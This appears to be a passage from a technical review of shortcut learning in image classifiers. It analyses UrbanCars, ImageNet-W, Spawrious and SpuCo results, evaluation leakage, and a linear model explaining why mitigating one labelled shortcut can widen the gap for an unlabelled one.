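$A_b$ is the accuracy on examples where only the background disagrees with the label, $A_c$ is the accuracy where only the object disagrees, and $A_{bc}$ is the accuracy where both disagree. The background and object gaps are *single-shortcut gaps*.

For ERM, Li and colleagues report an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6% and gaps of 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. Subtracting each gap from 97.6 gives the lower three accuracies in the table. The accuracy where both cues agree with the label follows from the weighted average:

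$$\frac{97.6-0.0475\,(82.3)-0.0475\,(86.4)-0.0025\,(28.4)}{0.9025}\approx 99.2.$$

The network is almost perfect on images where both cues help, but does much worse than a coin toss where both mislead. This failure barely affects in-distribution accuracy, which would have been only 0.07 points lower if the network had got every image with two misleading cues wrong. The joint gap is also more than twice the sum of the two single-shortcut gaps, so a test that changed one cue at a time would have greatly underestimated the drop in accuracy.

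### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy over all eight groups would register the failure, but it usually reflects only the images where both cues mislead. Suppose a method raises accuracy on those images from 28% to 45%. It also raises accuracy from 82% to 95% where only the background misleads, but lowers it from 86% to 60% where only the object does. Worst-group accuracy rises by 17 points even though the method has made the object a more damaging shortcut, which the two single-shortcut gaps do show.

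Gaps can also be misleading because they are relative to in-distribution accuracy, so a method can shrink them by doing worse on ordinary images. When Li and colleagues gave methods both sets of labels, group-balanced subsampling had a joint gap of only 6.3 points, compared with 16.4 for group DRO. But subsampling's in-distribution accuracy was 71.1%, against 91.6% for group DRO, so it correctly classified only 64.8% of the images with two misleading cues, while group DRO correctly classified 75.2%. The gaps also pool the two classes, so good results on urban cars can partly hide a large failure on country cars.

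*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) recommends reporting results for every combination of agreeing and disagreeing shortcuts. With $k$ shortcuts there are $2^k$ combinations, so UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, has four, and a dataset with eight shortcuts has 256. Full reporting is therefore practical only when a dataset has few shortcuts or a very large test set.

None of these measures works if only the labelled attribute defines the groups. On new images with the training set's proportions, a classifier that uses only the object would score 95% in each group defined by car and background, like the shortcut classifier in the previous section. The ERM network would score about 80% where the background disagrees with the label (0.95 × 82.3 + 0.05 × 28.4), which hides its 28.4% accuracy where the object disagrees too.

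On a test set balanced for the object, the object-only classifier would get 50% in every background group. The developer would then notice that something was wrong even without object labels, but wouldn't know which cue was responsible. Somebody has to control the object when composing such a test set, and a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut cannot do so deliberately.

### ImageNet-W and shortcuts in ordinary photographs

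ImageNet has no shortcut labels, so researchers cannot sort its images into groups. Instead, they edit the test images to change a suspected cue and measure how far accuracy falls. Li and colleagues did this for a cue that nobody had inserted on purpose. Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Heatmaps showed that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, focused on the watermark when it recognised cartons. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

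Li and colleagues made the test set ImageNet-W by printing a half-transparent white watermark across the middle of every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. They mainly report how much it changes accuracy over all 1,000 classes and on cartons alone. A model that uses the watermark as evidence for a carton should get worse overall but better on cartons. The table gives five of the 19 results they list.

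| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Change with watermark | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50 trained with mixed image patches (CutMix) | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 |
| ViT-L/16, a vision transformer | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on image–caption pairs | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, pretrained on 3.6 billion images | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |

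In the published results, the models fell by an average of 10.7 points overall and rose by an average of 26.7 points on cartons. The overall average depends heavily on the mix of models, because the seven versions of ResNet-50 fell by 19.0 points on average and the ten vision transformers by 5.4. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the averages don't describe current ones.

Even the CLIP models became better at recognising cartons, although they had not trained on ImageNet's labelled images. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some of the CLIP models, which may explain the improvement. The shortcut may therefore have come from carton photographs on the web, and collecting more of them would not necessarily remove it.

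The overall fall in accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance on this shortcut, because text across the middle of a picture can also hide the object. For ResNet-50, the average probability assigned to "carton" rose by 7.6 points, much less than the 26.7-point fall in accuracy. For a CLIP model trained on two billion images, that probability rose by 0.03 points while accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Much of the fall in accuracy presumably came from confusion between other classes.

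The wording of the watermark also matters. ResNet-50 lost about 27 points with the chosen text, but only 6 with either the Chinese numerals from one to six or the English word "shortcut". Of the seven texts Li and colleagues tried, the chosen one caused the largest drop and looked most like the original watermarks.

The rise in accuracy on cartons is more specific evidence of reliance on the shortcut, since obscuring an object should not make it easier to recognise. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each carton image counts for two percentage points, and CLIP's 12-point rise amounts to six images.

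Li and colleagues combined ImageNet-W with existing tests for two other cues. They measured reliance on texture by the drop in accuracy on pictures redrawn in other styles, and reliance on background by the difference in accuracy between objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and from random classes. A retrained ResNet-50 lost 25.4 points on ImageNet-W, 69.4 on one restyled set and 5.2 on the background test. The edits differ in severity, so these figures can't be used to rank the cues by importance. The tests also change one cue at a time, so they don't measure the loss in accuracy when several cues change together.

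### Spawrious and SpuCo

Some benchmarks contain several spurious correlations without testing for a withheld attribute. Spawrious, which Lynch and colleagues released in 2023, consists of generated pictures of dogs, with the breed as the label and the location as the spurious attribute. In its one-to-one splits, each breed has its own typical location. In the many-to-many splits, a set of breeds shares a set of locations, and the pairing changes between training and testing. A model that learns this pairing can use the location to narrow down the breed, but it still needs the dog's features to identify which breed it is.

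These many-to-many splits seem harder to fix even with full labels. In Alavi's runs on the hard versions, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 55.1% to 80.1% on the one-to-one split, but only from 34.1% to 40.2% on the many-to-many split. Location is a single attribute, and one set of labels covers all of it, so this result doesn't measure the effect of leaving another shortcut unlabelled.

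The two new datasets in the SpuCo software package are closer to ordinary photographs. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted benchmarks with several spurious correlations of varying difficulty, and with noise in the labels and images. They say the earlier "Whac-a-mole" data has only one spurious feature, but UrbanCars, which is part of that data, has more than one.

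The larger dataset, SpuCoAnimals, contains ImageNet photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Land and water backgrounds are the shortcut for the birds, and indoor and outdoor backgrounds are the shortcut for the dogs. In each class, 10,000 training images have the typical background and 500 have the other. ERM's accuracy on the four minority groups ranged from 8.3% for small dogs outdoors to 33.2% for landbirds on water. CLIP labelled the backgrounds by matching each picture to short captions, so some test images may be in the wrong group.

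SpuCoAnimals is less suited than UrbanCars to finding cases where a method reduces reliance on one shortcut but increases reliance on another. Each of its correlations applies to a different pair of classes, so no class has two shortcuts that could substitute for each other, as the background and the object can in UrbanCars. A researcher could still label the bird backgrounds, leave the dog backgrounds unlabelled and test whether a method reduces reliance on the background only for birds.

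The other dataset, SpuCoMNIST, shows why correlation strength alone does not adequately describe a benchmark. Models classify handwritten digits, and a coloured patch behind the digit matches its class in 99.5% of training images. Joshi and colleagues kept that percentage fixed and varied the patch size. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch, 66.0% with a medium one and 97.0% with a small one. A method that works on an easily learned shortcut in a benchmark may be used on data with a subtler one, or the reverse, even if both shortcuts match the label equally often.

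### Sampling error in small test groups

The UrbanCars test set has 500 images, which leaves 62 or 63 in each of its eight groups. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{62.5}}\approx 0.051,$$

or about 5 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 90%. Each gap pools two groups, which reduces the standard error to 3.6 points at the same accuracy. SpuCoAnimals has 500 test images per group, and the corresponding figure there is 1.8 points.

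Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is the lowest of eight noisy measurements, so it is biased downward. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all eight groups, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 73% on average. Some of the difference between a model's average and worst-group accuracy can therefore be due to chance.

Repeated training runs don't remove this error when they all use the same test images. The margins on published scores usually describe only the variation between runs. On UrbanCars, Alavi reports 88.5 ± 0.4% for ShortcutProbe, which refits the last layer without attribute labels, and 86.9 ± 1.0% for last-layer retraining with those labels. The 1.6-point difference corresponds to one image in a group of 62.

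Comparisons between methods are more precise than these standard errors suggest, because the methods classify the same images and tend to misclassify many of the same ones. A proper test would count the images that two methods classify differently. Still, a change of one or two points is weak evidence that a method has increased or reduced reliance on a shortcut, whereas ERM's joint gap of 69 points is far beyond sampling error.

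### Leakage through model selection

To measure reliance on an unlabelled shortcut, its labels must be withheld during model selection as well as training. Li and colleagues trained each UrbanCars model for 300 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They computed that accuracy over all eight groups, even for methods that train without attribute labels. Those methods still used labels for both shortcuts to choose which version to keep, so their scores overstate the accuracy a developer without those labels could expect.

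For methods that train with labels for one shortcut, Li and colleagues followed the design more closely and defined the validation groups by that shortcut alone. They also selected ERM models using labels for both attributes, for the background only, and for the object only. Each gap changed by less than one point across the three selections. But all three used the same validation images, in which neither the background nor the object predicts the label, as in the test set.

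This balance leaks information about the object labels, because whoever composed the validation set used them to balance it. The object-only classifier would do as badly on this set as on the balanced test set, so a developer who selects by background labels alone would reject that classifier, even though the object labels never enter the calculation.

Alavi avoids both problems with model selection by fixing the length of training in advance and keeping the last version of every model. Another option is to select models on validation data with the same correlations as the training set. SpuCoAnimals provides such a validation set, with 500 typical and 25 atypical images in each class.

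### Leakage through refitting on balanced images

The balance matters even more when a method trains on the validation set. In any random half of the official UrbanCars validation set, neither shortcut helps much in predicting the label. A method that refits the last layer on such a half with class labels alone could therefore benefit nearly as much as if it had both sets of attribute labels.

Half of the set contains 250 images, or about 31 per group. A developer who instead balanced the training set over both attributes would have only 80 images, because its smallest groups have ten each. So a method described as needing no group labels can have about three times as many balanced images as one that has a group label for every training example.

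The methods in published comparisons differ in which images they use. EVaLS (Ghaznavi and colleagues) refits the last layer on images with unusually high or low losses. ShortcutProbe (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) discourages the new last layer from using features that wrongly classified images share with correctly classified ones.

| Method and source | Images for refitting the last layer | Basis for choosing a model |
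|---|---|---|
| DFR, as run by Li and colleagues | Training images, balanced over the labelled attributes | Worst group in the validation set, with the same labels |
| DFR, as described by Ghaznavi and colleagues | Validation or held-out training images, balanced with group labels | Worst group in the validation set |
| EVaLS | Part of the validation set, without group labels | Lowest accuracy over automatically inferred subsets of the rest |
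| ShortcutProbe | Half of the validation set, without group labels | Lowest class accuracy on the other half |

Scores for "DFR" on UrbanCars are not interchangeable, because they can come from different versions of the method. Li and colleagues' version had a joint gap of 45.2 points even with both sets of labels, but they fitted its last layer only to training images that the network had already seen.

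Ghaznavi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the UrbanCars images they used for model selection were close to balanced. They split each class into two inferred subsets and compared each minority group's share of one subset with its share of the other. For one class, the shares of the three minority groups differed by 17.7, 23.5 and 62.1 percentage points. Differences like these can easily arise with balanced images. But if images with two misleading cues had made up only 0.25% of the class, as in the training set, even a 17.7-point difference in their share would have required one subset to contain less than 1.5% of the class. EVaLS's worst-group accuracy of 82.1% on UrbanCars may therefore be due in large part to the images used for model selection.

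The same question applies to ShortcutProbe's 88.5% in Alavi's comparison, because the method refits on validation images by design. If those were the official balanced images, both the refit and the choice of model by class accuracy would penalise reliance on either shortcut. This would explain how a method with only class labels could match one with full group labels.

As a control on other datasets, Zheng and colleagues refitted the last layer on the same half of the validation set with class labels alone, and compared the result with ShortcutProbe. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

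| Dataset | ERM | Refit with class labels only | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |

In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The plain refit produces almost all of the improvement over ERM there, and ShortcutProbe adds half a point. In CelebA's validation set, hair colour and gender remain correlated, and ShortcutProbe improves on the plain refit by 11 points. ShortcutProbe can therefore do more than exploit a balanced set, but its total gain over ERM on Waterbirds is weak evidence of how well it detects shortcuts.

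Zheng and colleagues also tried ShortcutProbe with training images instead of validation images, and it barely improved on ERM on Waterbirds. They attribute this to the network already classifying most of the training images correctly, which leaves few errors to learn from. The 95% correlation in those images could also be the reason. Refitting on new images with the same correlations would distinguish the two explanations, and would also match the situation of a developer who doesn't know which attributes to balance.

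## What happened when only one of two shortcuts was labelled

Li and colleagues used UrbanCars to test what happens when only one of its two shortcuts, the background and the co-occurring object, is labelled. They trained models with group DRO, domain-independent training (DI), group-balanced subsampling (SUBG) and last-layer retraining (DFR), using labels for the background only, the object only, or both. They selected models using the same labels as in training, on validation images balanced over both attributes.

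The table gives the single-label results, averaged over six training runs. ERM uses the labels only for model selection. A negative gap means accuracy was higher on the atypical images than in distribution.

| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
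| Background | DI | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | SUBG | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | ERM | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | DI | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | SUBG | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Every method had a smaller gap than ERM for the labelled attribute and a larger gap for the unlabelled one. With background labels, group DRO cut the background gap from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the object gap rose from 11.3 to 26.9. SUBG with object labels had the largest increase, with a background gap of 60.2 points, compared with 15.4 for ERM. Its accuracy on cars where only the background was atypical was 32.9%, compared with 82.2% for ERM.

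This pattern, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut widens the gap for another, is known as the *Whac-a-Mole effect*. Li and colleagues conclude that methods that use shortcut labels mitigate the labelled shortcut but amplify the unlabelled one. Their summary omits the joint gap, shown in the last column of the table, which shrank in all eight cases.

### What the single-label results support

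The results bear on three separate claims: that the unlabelled shortcut stays, that its gap widens, and that the worst group gets worse.

All eight classifiers still relied on the unlabelled shortcut, with a gap of at least 13.6 points for that attribute. This is expected if balancing over one attribute leaves the other as predictive as before.

The evidence for a wider gap is also strong for every method except DFR. With the other three methods, the gap for the unlabelled attribute was 15.6 to 44.8 points larger than ERM's. With DFR, the increases were only 2.3 and 3.7 points, which could be chance because each gap is based on about 125 test images. DFR was also the least effective against the labelled shortcut.

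The third claim is wrong for these data. On images where both cues disagree with the label, ERM scored about 29%, and the debiasing methods scored from 30.7% (SUBG with object labels) to 69.5% (DI with background labels). The improvements for SUBG and DFR with object labels, 1.9 and 3.7 points, are again small enough to be due to chance, but there is no evidence of a decline.

But these accuracies pool the two classes, so one class could still have got worse in one of the eight cases. In Alavi's ERM runs on the same benchmark, accuracy where both cues disagree was 37.1% for the two classes together but 20.0% for the worse class.

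### A wider gap and greater reliance

A gap can be wider even if the model doesn't rely more on the unlabelled attribute. The object gap, for example, covers only images where the background agrees with the label, but the gap for images where it disagrees can also be calculated from the published figures. The next table gives the fall in accuracy, in points, when the unlabelled attribute switches from agreeing to disagreeing with the label.

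| Labels | Method | Fall where the labelled attribute agrees | Fall where the labelled attribute disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 12.9 | 53.9 |
| Background | Group DRO | 28.7 | 52.3 |
| Background | DI | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| Background | SUBG | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Background | DFR | 15.0 | 49.1 |
| Object | ERM | 17.0 | 57.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 33.2 | 54.4 |
| Object | DI | 38.0 | 38.6 |
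| Object | SUBG | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Object | DFR | 20.7 | 56.3 |

With background labels, SUBG dropped about 38 points when the object was atypical, whatever the background. ERM dropped 13 points on a typical background and 54 on an atypical one. Averaged over the two kinds of background, the drop was only slightly larger for SUBG (38 points) than for ERM (33 points), although SUBG's object gap was more than three times as large. DI's average drop was 28 points.

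In seven of the eight cases, the unlabelled attribute reduced accuracy more where the labelled attribute agreed with the class label and less where it disagreed. The exception is SUBG with object labels. An atypical background lowered its accuracy by more than 60 points with either kind of object, so this classifier did depend more on the background than ERM did.

Accuracy on the whole test set, which is balanced over the eight groups, supports the same conclusion. ERM classified between 74% and 75% of the images correctly. Group DRO scored 74.5% with either set of labels, because it made fewer errors on images where the labelled attribute is atypical but more on images where only the unlabelled one is. DI with background labels raised accuracy to 82.5%, while SUBG with object labels lowered it to 63.9%.

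DI, SUBG and DFR all had higher test accuracy with background labels than with object labels. The background also had the larger gap under ERM. A developer who could label only one attribute would have done better to label the background, but would have needed to know about both attributes to compare them.

### What labelling both attributes buys and costs

With labels for both attributes, Li and colleagues obtained the following results. The last two columns follow from their figures by arithmetic.

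| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy where both disagree | Accuracy on the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 28.4% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| DI | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| SUBG | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 44.5% | 74.3% |

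No method widened any of the three gaps, and DI almost eliminated all of them. Group DRO and DI also did much better than ERM on the full test set. SUBG did worse than ERM there despite its small gaps, and DFR did about as well as ERM.

In-distribution accuracy fell by 6 to 26.5 points. Adding the second set of labels also made group DRO less accurate on cars where only the background was atypical. It classified 91.8% of them correctly with background labels alone and 80.7% with both sets, compared with 82.3% for ERM. However, group DRO's accuracy where both cues disagree rose from 39.5% to 75.2%.

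Much of the cost comes from dividing the data. Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups, so two classes and $k$ attributes give $2^{k+1}$ groups. If every attribute agrees with the label in 95% of images, independently of the others, the smallest group holds a fraction $0.05^k$ of its class. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per class, which gives these expected sizes:

| Labelled attributes | Groups | Images in the smallest group | Images left after subsampling |
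|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | usually none |

Eighty images are very few for training a 50-layer network, which explains SUBG's low in-distribution accuracy with both sets of labels. A third attribute of the same strength would usually leave at least one group empty. To keep ten images in the smallest group, the training set would need 80,000 images per class.

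Subsampling discards a lot of data even with only one attribute labelled. The full training set has 400 images where the object disagrees with the label. After SUBG balances over the background, about 40 are left. They are still 5% of the remaining data, but the network has a tenth as many examples from which to learn that the object is unreliable.

DI avoids this loss because its shared feature extractor trains on all 8,000 images. With both attributes labelled, it has four classifier heads, one for each combination of background and object. The head for urban backgrounds with urban objects trains on 3,610 urban cars and only 10 country cars. The head for country backgrounds with country objects has the reverse imbalance, and each of the other two heads trains on 190 cars of each class. Adding the heads' scores presumably cancels the opposite biases of the two unbalanced heads.

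### Why DFR's results differ between papers

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars with the published generator and used several methods to train models on it, with labels for both attributes. One method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats each combination of background and object as a separate environment. It penalises a model if rescaling the model's outputs would lower the loss in any one environment. The table gives averages over three runs.

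| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst of the eight groups | Joint gap in Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 20.0% | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 95.0% | 6.8 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 80.5% | 16.4 |
| IRM | 95.4% | 10.9 | 6.1 | 26.5 | 66.7% | not tested |
| DFR | 94.2% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 86.9% | 45.2 |

The joint gaps for ERM and group DRO differ by 6 to 8 points between the two papers, which could be because Alavi trained for 100 passes through the data and Li and colleagues for 300. DFR's joint gap differs by more than 40 points because the two papers refit the last layer on different images.

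Li and colleagues used a balanced sample of 80 training images, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so many different linear classifiers can separate the images. If the network had already learned to classify even the atypical images correctly, training a new last layer on their features would also do little to reduce the weight on a shortcut.

Alavi used validation images that the network had not trained on. The rebuilt validation set has 1,000 images, 125 in each of the eight groups, which is twice the number that Li and colleagues state. The procedure also includes a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and it averages the classifiers from 20 balanced subsets. Alavi did not test the version that refits on training images, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

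This changes the ranking of the methods. DFR had by far the largest joint gap of the four debiasing methods in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the smallest of the three in Alavi's. DFR also needs attribute labels for only 1,000 images, whereas group DRO needs them for all 8,000 training images and the validation set.

However, the balanced validation set could be hard to collect. At the training set's proportions, finding 125 images where both cues disagree with the class label would require searching about 50,000 images per class. UrbanCars avoids this search because its images are composites, which researchers can make in any proportion.

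Alavi gave these methods labels for both attributes and did not repeat the single-label runs, so the UrbanCars evidence on withheld labels comes only from Li and colleagues. On a different two-shortcut benchmark, Ghaznavi and colleagues found much lower accuracy for last-layer retraining with one set of labels, which supports the claim that a model keeps relying on an unlabelled shortcut.

### Methods built for several labelled attributes

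More recent methods try to use several sets of attribute labels without dividing the data into ever smaller groups. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *BAdd*, deliberately supply the shortcut to the model during training so that the model's own features need not encode it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a separate network to predict the labelled attributes, and take its feature vector $b(x)$ for each image.
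2. Train the main network with $b(x)$ added to its own feature vector $h(x)$, so that the final layer computes its prediction from the sum:

$$\hat y=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W(h(x)+b(x))+\rho\big).$$

3. Remove $b(x)$ and refit the final layer on $h(x)$ alone.

Here $W$ and $\rho$ are the weights and offsets of the final layer. The argument for the method is that typical images dominate the updates in ordinary training. Once an ordinary network has learned a shortcut, its loss is low on typical images and high on atypical ones. An update that helps the atypical images makes the network rely less on the shortcut. This raises the loss on the far more numerous typical images, so the next updates reverse the change.

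With $b(x)$ in the sum, the loss on typical images stays low even if $h(x)$ contains no information about the shortcut. The updates therefore come mainly from atypical images and push $h(x)$ towards the core feature. Sarridis and colleagues support this account by plotting the loss on typical images while training on coloured digits. The loss spikes repeatedly in ordinary training and stays near zero with BAdd.

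On UrbanCars, BAdd reached 91.0% in-distribution accuracy, with a background gap of 4.3 points, an object gap of 1.6 and a joint gap of 3.9. These gaps are smaller than those of group DRO and DFR, whose figures Sarridis and colleagues take from Li and colleagues. But their comparison leaves out DI, for which Li and colleagues reported gaps of 2.2, 1.0 and −0.4 points. On the whole test set, the two methods are nearly equal, at 88.6% for BAdd and 88.3% for DI. BAdd therefore does not clearly improve on DI, a method from 2019, on this benchmark.

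BAdd did better against its competitors on a digit dataset with two colour shortcuts, one in the digit and one in the background. When each colour matched the digit's class in 99% of training images, BAdd scored 69.5% on unbiased test images, compared with 25.5% for ordinary training and 42.0% for the best of four other debiasing methods. Those four again did not include DI.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, extend the idea in a method called Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM). It trains one encoder, a network that produces a feature vector, for each labelled attribute. In the first stage the final layer receives the main features plus a weighted sum of the attribute features:

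$$h'=h+\sum_j\alpha_j b_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(\cos(h,b_j))}{\sum_m\exp(\cos(h,b_m))}.$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. An attribute gets more weight for an image when its features resemble the image's main features, because that attribute is the most likely to be influencing them.

In the second stage, the final layer receives only $h$, and a penalty discourages sensitivity to the attributes. The method takes the part of each $b_j$ that is at right angles to $h$ and penalises the slope of the loss in that direction:

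$$l_j=b_j-\frac{h^\top b_j}{\|h\|^2}\,h,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+0.01\sum_j\big(\nabla_h\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\cdot l_j\big)^2.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. Dwivedi and colleagues call the outcome "provable invariance" to the known shortcuts, which is too strong because a small penalty on the training images reduces the slope but doesn't guarantee that it is zero. The slope is also close to zero whenever the model is confident and correct, so typical images that a shortcut helps to classify contribute almost nothing to the penalty.

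GMBM raised accuracy on the two-colour digits to 74.6%, about five points above BAdd. The results on photographs were mixed. In one test, models classified the gender of people in everyday scenes, with sports and kitchen objects as the shortcuts. Where sports objects conflicted with the usual association, GMBM scored 83.9% and BAdd 77.8%. For kitchen objects, BAdd scored 83.05%, but GMBM's accuracy is given as 83.35% in a table and 82.35% in the text, so which method was ahead depends on which figure is right. Dwivedi and colleagues do not report how much these accuracies varied between runs, and they did not test GMBM on UrbanCars.

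GMBM adds one encoder per attribute, so its size grows linearly with the number of attributes rather than doubling with each one. Both GMBM and BAdd still need a label for every attribute they are meant to suppress, but the network that supplies BAdd's attribute features can train on a different dataset that has those labels.

Neither paper tests a shortcut that has no labels. On UrbanCars with background labels only, BAdd's added features would mainly describe the background. The updates would then come mostly from images with atypical backgrounds, but the object still matches the label in 95% of them. The main network could reduce its loss on these images by learning the object instead of the car.

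## Why removing one shortcut can raise the errors tied to another

In the single-label UrbanCars experiments, debiasing against one shortcut shrank that shortcut's gap and the joint gap but widened the other shortcut's gap. Alavi explains this with a small linear model that has one core cue and several shortcut cues. Each cue points to one of two equally common classes and is right with a fixed probability, and the cues are independent given the label. A method *covers* a shortcut if it makes that cue right half the time in the training data, so that the cue no longer carries information about the label.

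### The additive rule

If a cue is right with probability $p$, seeing it multiplies the odds of the class it points to by $p/(1-p)$. The odds from independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. Each cue therefore has the weight

$$s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and a covered shortcut has a weight of zero. Logistic regression with unlimited data recovers exactly these weights, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

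Let $U$ be the set of uncovered shortcuts and $F$ the set of shortcuts that disagree with the label in a particular group. Where the core cue is right, the model's score in favour of the correct class, called the *margin*, is

$$M(F)=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j\in U,\ j\notin F}s_j-\sum_{j\in U,\ j\in F}s_j.$$

The model classifies the group's examples correctly if the margin is positive and wrongly otherwise.

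In this example, the core cue is right 90% of the time, and two shortcuts, the background and the object, are each right 95% of the time. The next table gives the margins for examples where the core cue is right. The accuracies also include the 10% of examples where the core cue is wrong.

| Atypical cues | Margin, nothing covered | Margin, object covered | Accuracy, nothing covered | Accuracy, object covered | Accuracy, both covered |
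|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.09 | +5.14 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Background only | +2.20 | −0.75 | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Object only | +2.20 | +5.14 | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 0% | 0% | 90% |

When nothing is covered, the classifier in effect takes a majority vote of the three cues, because any two outweigh the third. Covering the object leaves the background and one other cue, and the prediction always follows the background because it has the larger weight. On images where only the background is atypical, accuracy drops from 90% to zero.

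The background's weight is 2.94 both before and after this change. The group does worse because the typical object no longer offsets the misleading background. A gap can therefore widen even when the model doesn't rely more on the shortcut.

Two general results follow from the rule. The lowest margin belongs to the groups where every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label:

$$\min_F M(F)=s_{\text{core}}-\sum_{j\in U}s_j.$$

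Covering shortcut $j$ removes one of the subtracted terms and raises this minimum by $s_j$, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall, though it may not rise. In the example, the margin where both shortcuts are atypical improves from −3.69 to −0.75, but accuracy stays at zero.

The second result concerns a particular group in which $j$ agrees with the label. Covering $j$ lowers that group's margin by $s_j$, and the group switches from right to wrong exactly when

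$$0<M(F)\le s_j.$$

The example meets this condition because 2.20 is less than 2.94, but this is not the usual outcome. Alavi simulated 200 random versions of the model with three shortcuts each. Among the 9,600 cases where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label, the rule predicted a switch from right to wrong in 813.

A guarantee about the worst group is also not a guarantee about performance under the change that occurs in use. Suppose every background becomes atypical while the object stays typical in 95% of images. The original classifier would classify 85.5% of these images correctly (0.95 × 90%), and the classifier with the object covered would classify none correctly.

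Covering every shortcut is unnecessary if the core cue is reliable enough. If $s_{\text{core}}$ is larger than the sum of the uncovered weights, the model classifies all groups correctly wherever the core cue is right. A core cue that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60. With both 95% shortcuts uncovered, the lowest margin is −1.29, but covering either one raises it to +1.65. Each additional uncovered shortcut raises the reliability required of the core cue, which must be right more than 95% of the time to outweigh one 95% shortcut and more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh two.

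To cover the fewest shortcuts necessary, a developer would start with the one that has the largest weight and work down. But the developer can rank only known shortcuts, and cannot tell when to stop if the sum of the remaining weights includes shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### Whether balancing is equivalent to randomising the cue

Alavi's model addresses a shortcut by editing each training image to give the attribute a random value. The group-based methods instead balance or reweight the data over the labelled attribute.

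For logistic regression with unlimited data, exact balancing produces the same distribution and the same model weights as editing. As in the earlier example with independent attributes, balancing makes the background right half the time and leaves the other cues as reliable as before. Group DRO sets its own group weights, so the equivalence holds for it only if those weights end up equal.

The equivalence also fails if the cues are dependent. With random backgrounds, the object still matches the class in 95% of images, but balancing over the background can change that share, which became 68% or 97.4% in the earlier examples.

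A partial correction helps less but also does less harm. If half of the images have a random object, the object still indicates the correct class 72.5% of the time and keeps a weight of 0.97. The margin for images where only the background is atypical is then +0.22, so the model still classifies that group correctly. In Alavi's simulations, when every image had random values for the covered shortcuts, 98.4% of the predicted switches to wrong answers occurred. When half of the images did, 34.6% occurred. This may be why last-layer retraining, which reduced the labelled gap least on UrbanCars, also widened the other gap least.

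Balancing and editing can have different effects when a network fits its training data perfectly, as large networks often do. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) analysed linear regression with more features than training examples, where many solutions fit the data exactly. They studied the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which resembles what gradient descent tends to find. They proved that this solution can use a spurious feature even if the feature is independent of the target in the training data.

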